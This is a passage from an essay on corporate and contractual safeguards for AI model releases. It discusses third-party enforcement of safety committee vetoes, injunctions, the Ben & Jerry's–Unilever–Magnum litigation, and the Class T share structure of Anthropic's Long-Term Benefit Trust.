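A buyer could comply by sending its notice to an organisation that has no power to act on it, such as a think tank, which might do no more than publish a critical article. The recipient should therefore also have the right to sue.

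### Who can sue after closing

Once the former shareholders have been paid, they have little reason to sue over a safety committee. The developer is unlikely to sue either, because the buyer controls it. Sellers often appoint a representative to act for them after the sale, as the sellers of Auris did, but that representative's job is to collect money.

The contract can give a person or organisation that did not sign it an express right to enforce some of its terms, by naming them as a third-party beneficiary. Merger agreements commonly deny such rights to everyone except a short list of people, such as former directors whose legal costs the buyer has promised to cover, so the parties would have to add the safety beneficiary to that list.

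> An illustrative clause could read, "Each committee member and the outside trustee may enforce Schedule 1 in their own name, and a member keeps this right after leaving the committee. The parties may not amend Schedule 1 without the trustee's consent."

Without the second sentence, the buyer could pay the sellers' representative to agree to delete the schedule. The trustee should be an organisation that doesn't depend on the buyer for income or access to models, which rules out many evaluators. It also needs enough money to sue a very large company at short notice.

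If the buyer breaks the promise, a court can award damages, declare what the contract means, or issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Damages are a poor remedy because a committee member who loses a veto has lost no money, and the people a dangerous model might hurt are not parties to the contract.

Damages also come too late to stop a release. The sellers of Auris waited until 2026 for the final ruling on a sale that closed in 2019. Suppose the buyer announces on Monday that it will release a model on Friday without the committee's approval. By Wednesday, a beneficiary could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which would hold the release for perhaps two weeks, until the judge could hear arguments about a preliminary injunction. That injunction can last until trial. If the beneficiary waited until after Friday, a court could still order the buyer to switch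 off the model on its own servers. But if the buyer had published the model for download, no order could recover all the copies.

To get a preliminary injunction, the beneficiary normally has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will suffer irreparable harm (harm that money can't repair) without the order, and that the order would not be unfairly hard on the buyer. The buyer can acknowledge in the contract that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Judges don't have to accept this, but Delaware's courts often give it weight. The contract should also name the court, because a dispute over where to sue could take up the whole week.

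### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The best-documented test of such promises comes from outside AI, at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 for a reported $326 million and promised to keep an independent board to lead its social mission and protect its brand's integrity, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Ben & Jerry's later told a court that its founders had insisted on explicit language in the merger agreement, Fortune (2022) reported. By its account, the board had authority over the brand, its reputation and its goodwill.

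The arrangement lasted about two decades before it reached court. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop doing business in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever arranged to sell the brand and trademark rights to an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling the ice cream there. Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022 to block the sale. In August a judge refused a preliminary injunction because Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm, and the parties settled that December.

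A second court fight began in 2024. The independent board accused Unilever of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive and chair and blocking its political statements. Unilever replied that its contractual rights allowed its actions, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, and kept 19.9% of the shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. By late January six of Ben & Jerry's eight directors were off the board, and the two who remained had links to the parent company and Unilever. A retroactive nine-year term limit had disqualified three of the directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged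 Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum argued that the directors had become "ineligible" and that it had acted within its contractual rights, ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports.

The owner also stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. According to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026), the foundation says that the acquisition agreement required this funding and that the company had already approved it. The court let the foundation join the lawsuit.

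On 21 August 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in Ben & Jerry's suit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The disputes over payments and the governance of the board can continue. Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Magnum will replace Unilever as the main defendant.

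The court may still decide that Magnum broke the agreement, but the independent directors have been off the board for most of a year, and a developer could have released several models in that time. The ruling also shows why committee members need a right to sue in their own names. If only the company can sue, an owner that gains control of the company's board can end the lawsuit.

The case is encouraging in some ways for anyone drafting a safety promise. The independent board could challenge its owner in public, which DeepMind's Ethics Board is not known to have done. The change of defendant suggests that a promise can still bind someone after a second change of owner. A safety promise can also be more precise than a social mission. A judge can more easily tell whether a buyer completed six weeks of tests than decide which political statements an ice cream company should make.

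### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic built its protection into its shares instead of relying on a contract with a buyer. It is a public benefit corporation, and in 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company's success. The trust holds a Class T share that lets it elect directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In April 2026 the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in a forum discussion.

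Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class T directors make up a majority of the board, and the trust can generally elect and remove them. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

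The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) counts four of Anthropic's seven directors as trust-elected, but the trust has less control over one of them. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates that director but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders will probably control this committee. If the trust and the founders disagreed, each could count on three directors, and the seventh could decide the vote.

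#### How shareholders can change the trust

Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its announcement of the trust, that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Critics could not judge how strong this power was, because Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* urged the company to publish the agreement and promise to announce any changes.

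*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the version of the company's public charter in force shortly before the listing and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent, plus large majorities of several share classes. The power to dissolve the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement.

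The listing changed the balance of power again. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on certain special matters, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Public investors can't outvote either the founders or the trust, so the arrangement seems to protect the trust better against outside investors than against the people who run the company.

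The founders' extra votes can expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. The Class F and Class E shares disappear when it ends, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the others, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

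#### What would happen in a takeover

A hostile buyer would have little chance of taking control today. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would have at most 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders could still choose every director the trust doesn't appoint. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once the founders' votes expire, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms. A buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace the directors chosen by ordinary shareholders, and the trust would still appoint the majority.

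The trust would have a harder time stopping a purchase the founders wanted. The board would normally have to approve a merger before the shareholders voted on it. The founders could win an ordinary majority vote, and the Class T share has no vote on general shareholder matters. The trustees' main power would be to replace directors before the board approved the deal. Since they can freely replace only three of the seven directors, the decision could again depend on the seventh director.

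The merger contract would probably determine what happened to the Class T share. If the merger cancelled the share, the trust would lose its power over the board. The Standard reports that if someone outside the trust acquired the share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose. A buyer that owned the whole company would be the only shareholder left, and it would be very unlikely to sue directors for following its own instructions. Before agreeing to such a sale, the trustees should therefore demand a contract that they can enforce after closing.

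Even without a takeover, the trust has no direct veto over a model. It appoints directors and gives advice, while the board and managers run the company. The trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. No public account describes the trust removing a director over a safety decision, so outsiders don't know how it would use its power in a serious disagreement.

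### The buyer's case against these terms

A buyer has good reasons to dislike an outside committee. Jesse Fried, a law professor, argues that appointing guardians to protect a company's mission can hurt both the investors and the mission. He told Fortune (2026) that such arrangements must work for decades, so their designers should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the first guardians. His example was Ben & Jerry's.

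The committee would also divide responsibility. The buyer pays the damages if the committee approves a model that later injures people, and loses the revenue if the committee blocks a safe one. The buyer's managers might also test less carefully because they expect the committee to catch mistakes. The contract can reduce these problems by requiring both the committee and the buyer to approve a release. It should also specify that the committee's approval doesn't excuse the buyer from its legal duties.

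Deadlock is easier to prevent. A committee with an odd number of members can still split evenly if one seat is empty. Anthropic's board had a vacancy in October 2026, but its charter let the chief executive break a tie. A safety committee shouldn't give the tie-breaking vote to the executive who wants to launch. The contract could instead give the committee 21 days to decide after it receives all the test results. If the committee remained undecided, a named independent expert would have ten more days to decide. The buyer would get a decision within 31 days and could not release the model in the meantime. Treating the committee's silence as approval would give the buyer a reason to keep it short of members, while treating silence as refusal would let the committee block a model without giving a reason.

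The buyer's strongest objection is that the committee might block releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Its members might oppose a military customer, worry about jobs, or want to embarrass the new owner. The contract can limit this by restricting the veto to risks listed in the safety framework and requiring written reasons based on evidence. The buyer could ask an arbitrator to decide quickly whether a refusal rests on a listed risk. But a strict list might exclude a danger that nobody foresaw, so the parties could let the committee block a release over other risks of mass casualties if all its members agree.

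The contract also needs rules on conflicts of interest and misconduct. Members should have no stake in a competitor or in the earn-out. In September 2026 Magnum accused Mittal, the former Ben & Jerry's chair, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Whether or not the accusation is true, it shows why an owner will want a way to remove members and why someone other than the owner should decide. An arbitrator can suspend a member during an inquiry and let the other members choose a temporary replacement.

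An expiry date would partly address Fried's concern about future guardians. The committee's powers could lapse after five years unless the buyer and the outside trustee agreed to renew them. That would free the buyer from an arrangement that had stopped working, but it might also end the protection just as the models became more dangerous. The parties could instead require a review of the committee every five years and let its powers continue unless an arbitrator found that it no longer served its purpose.
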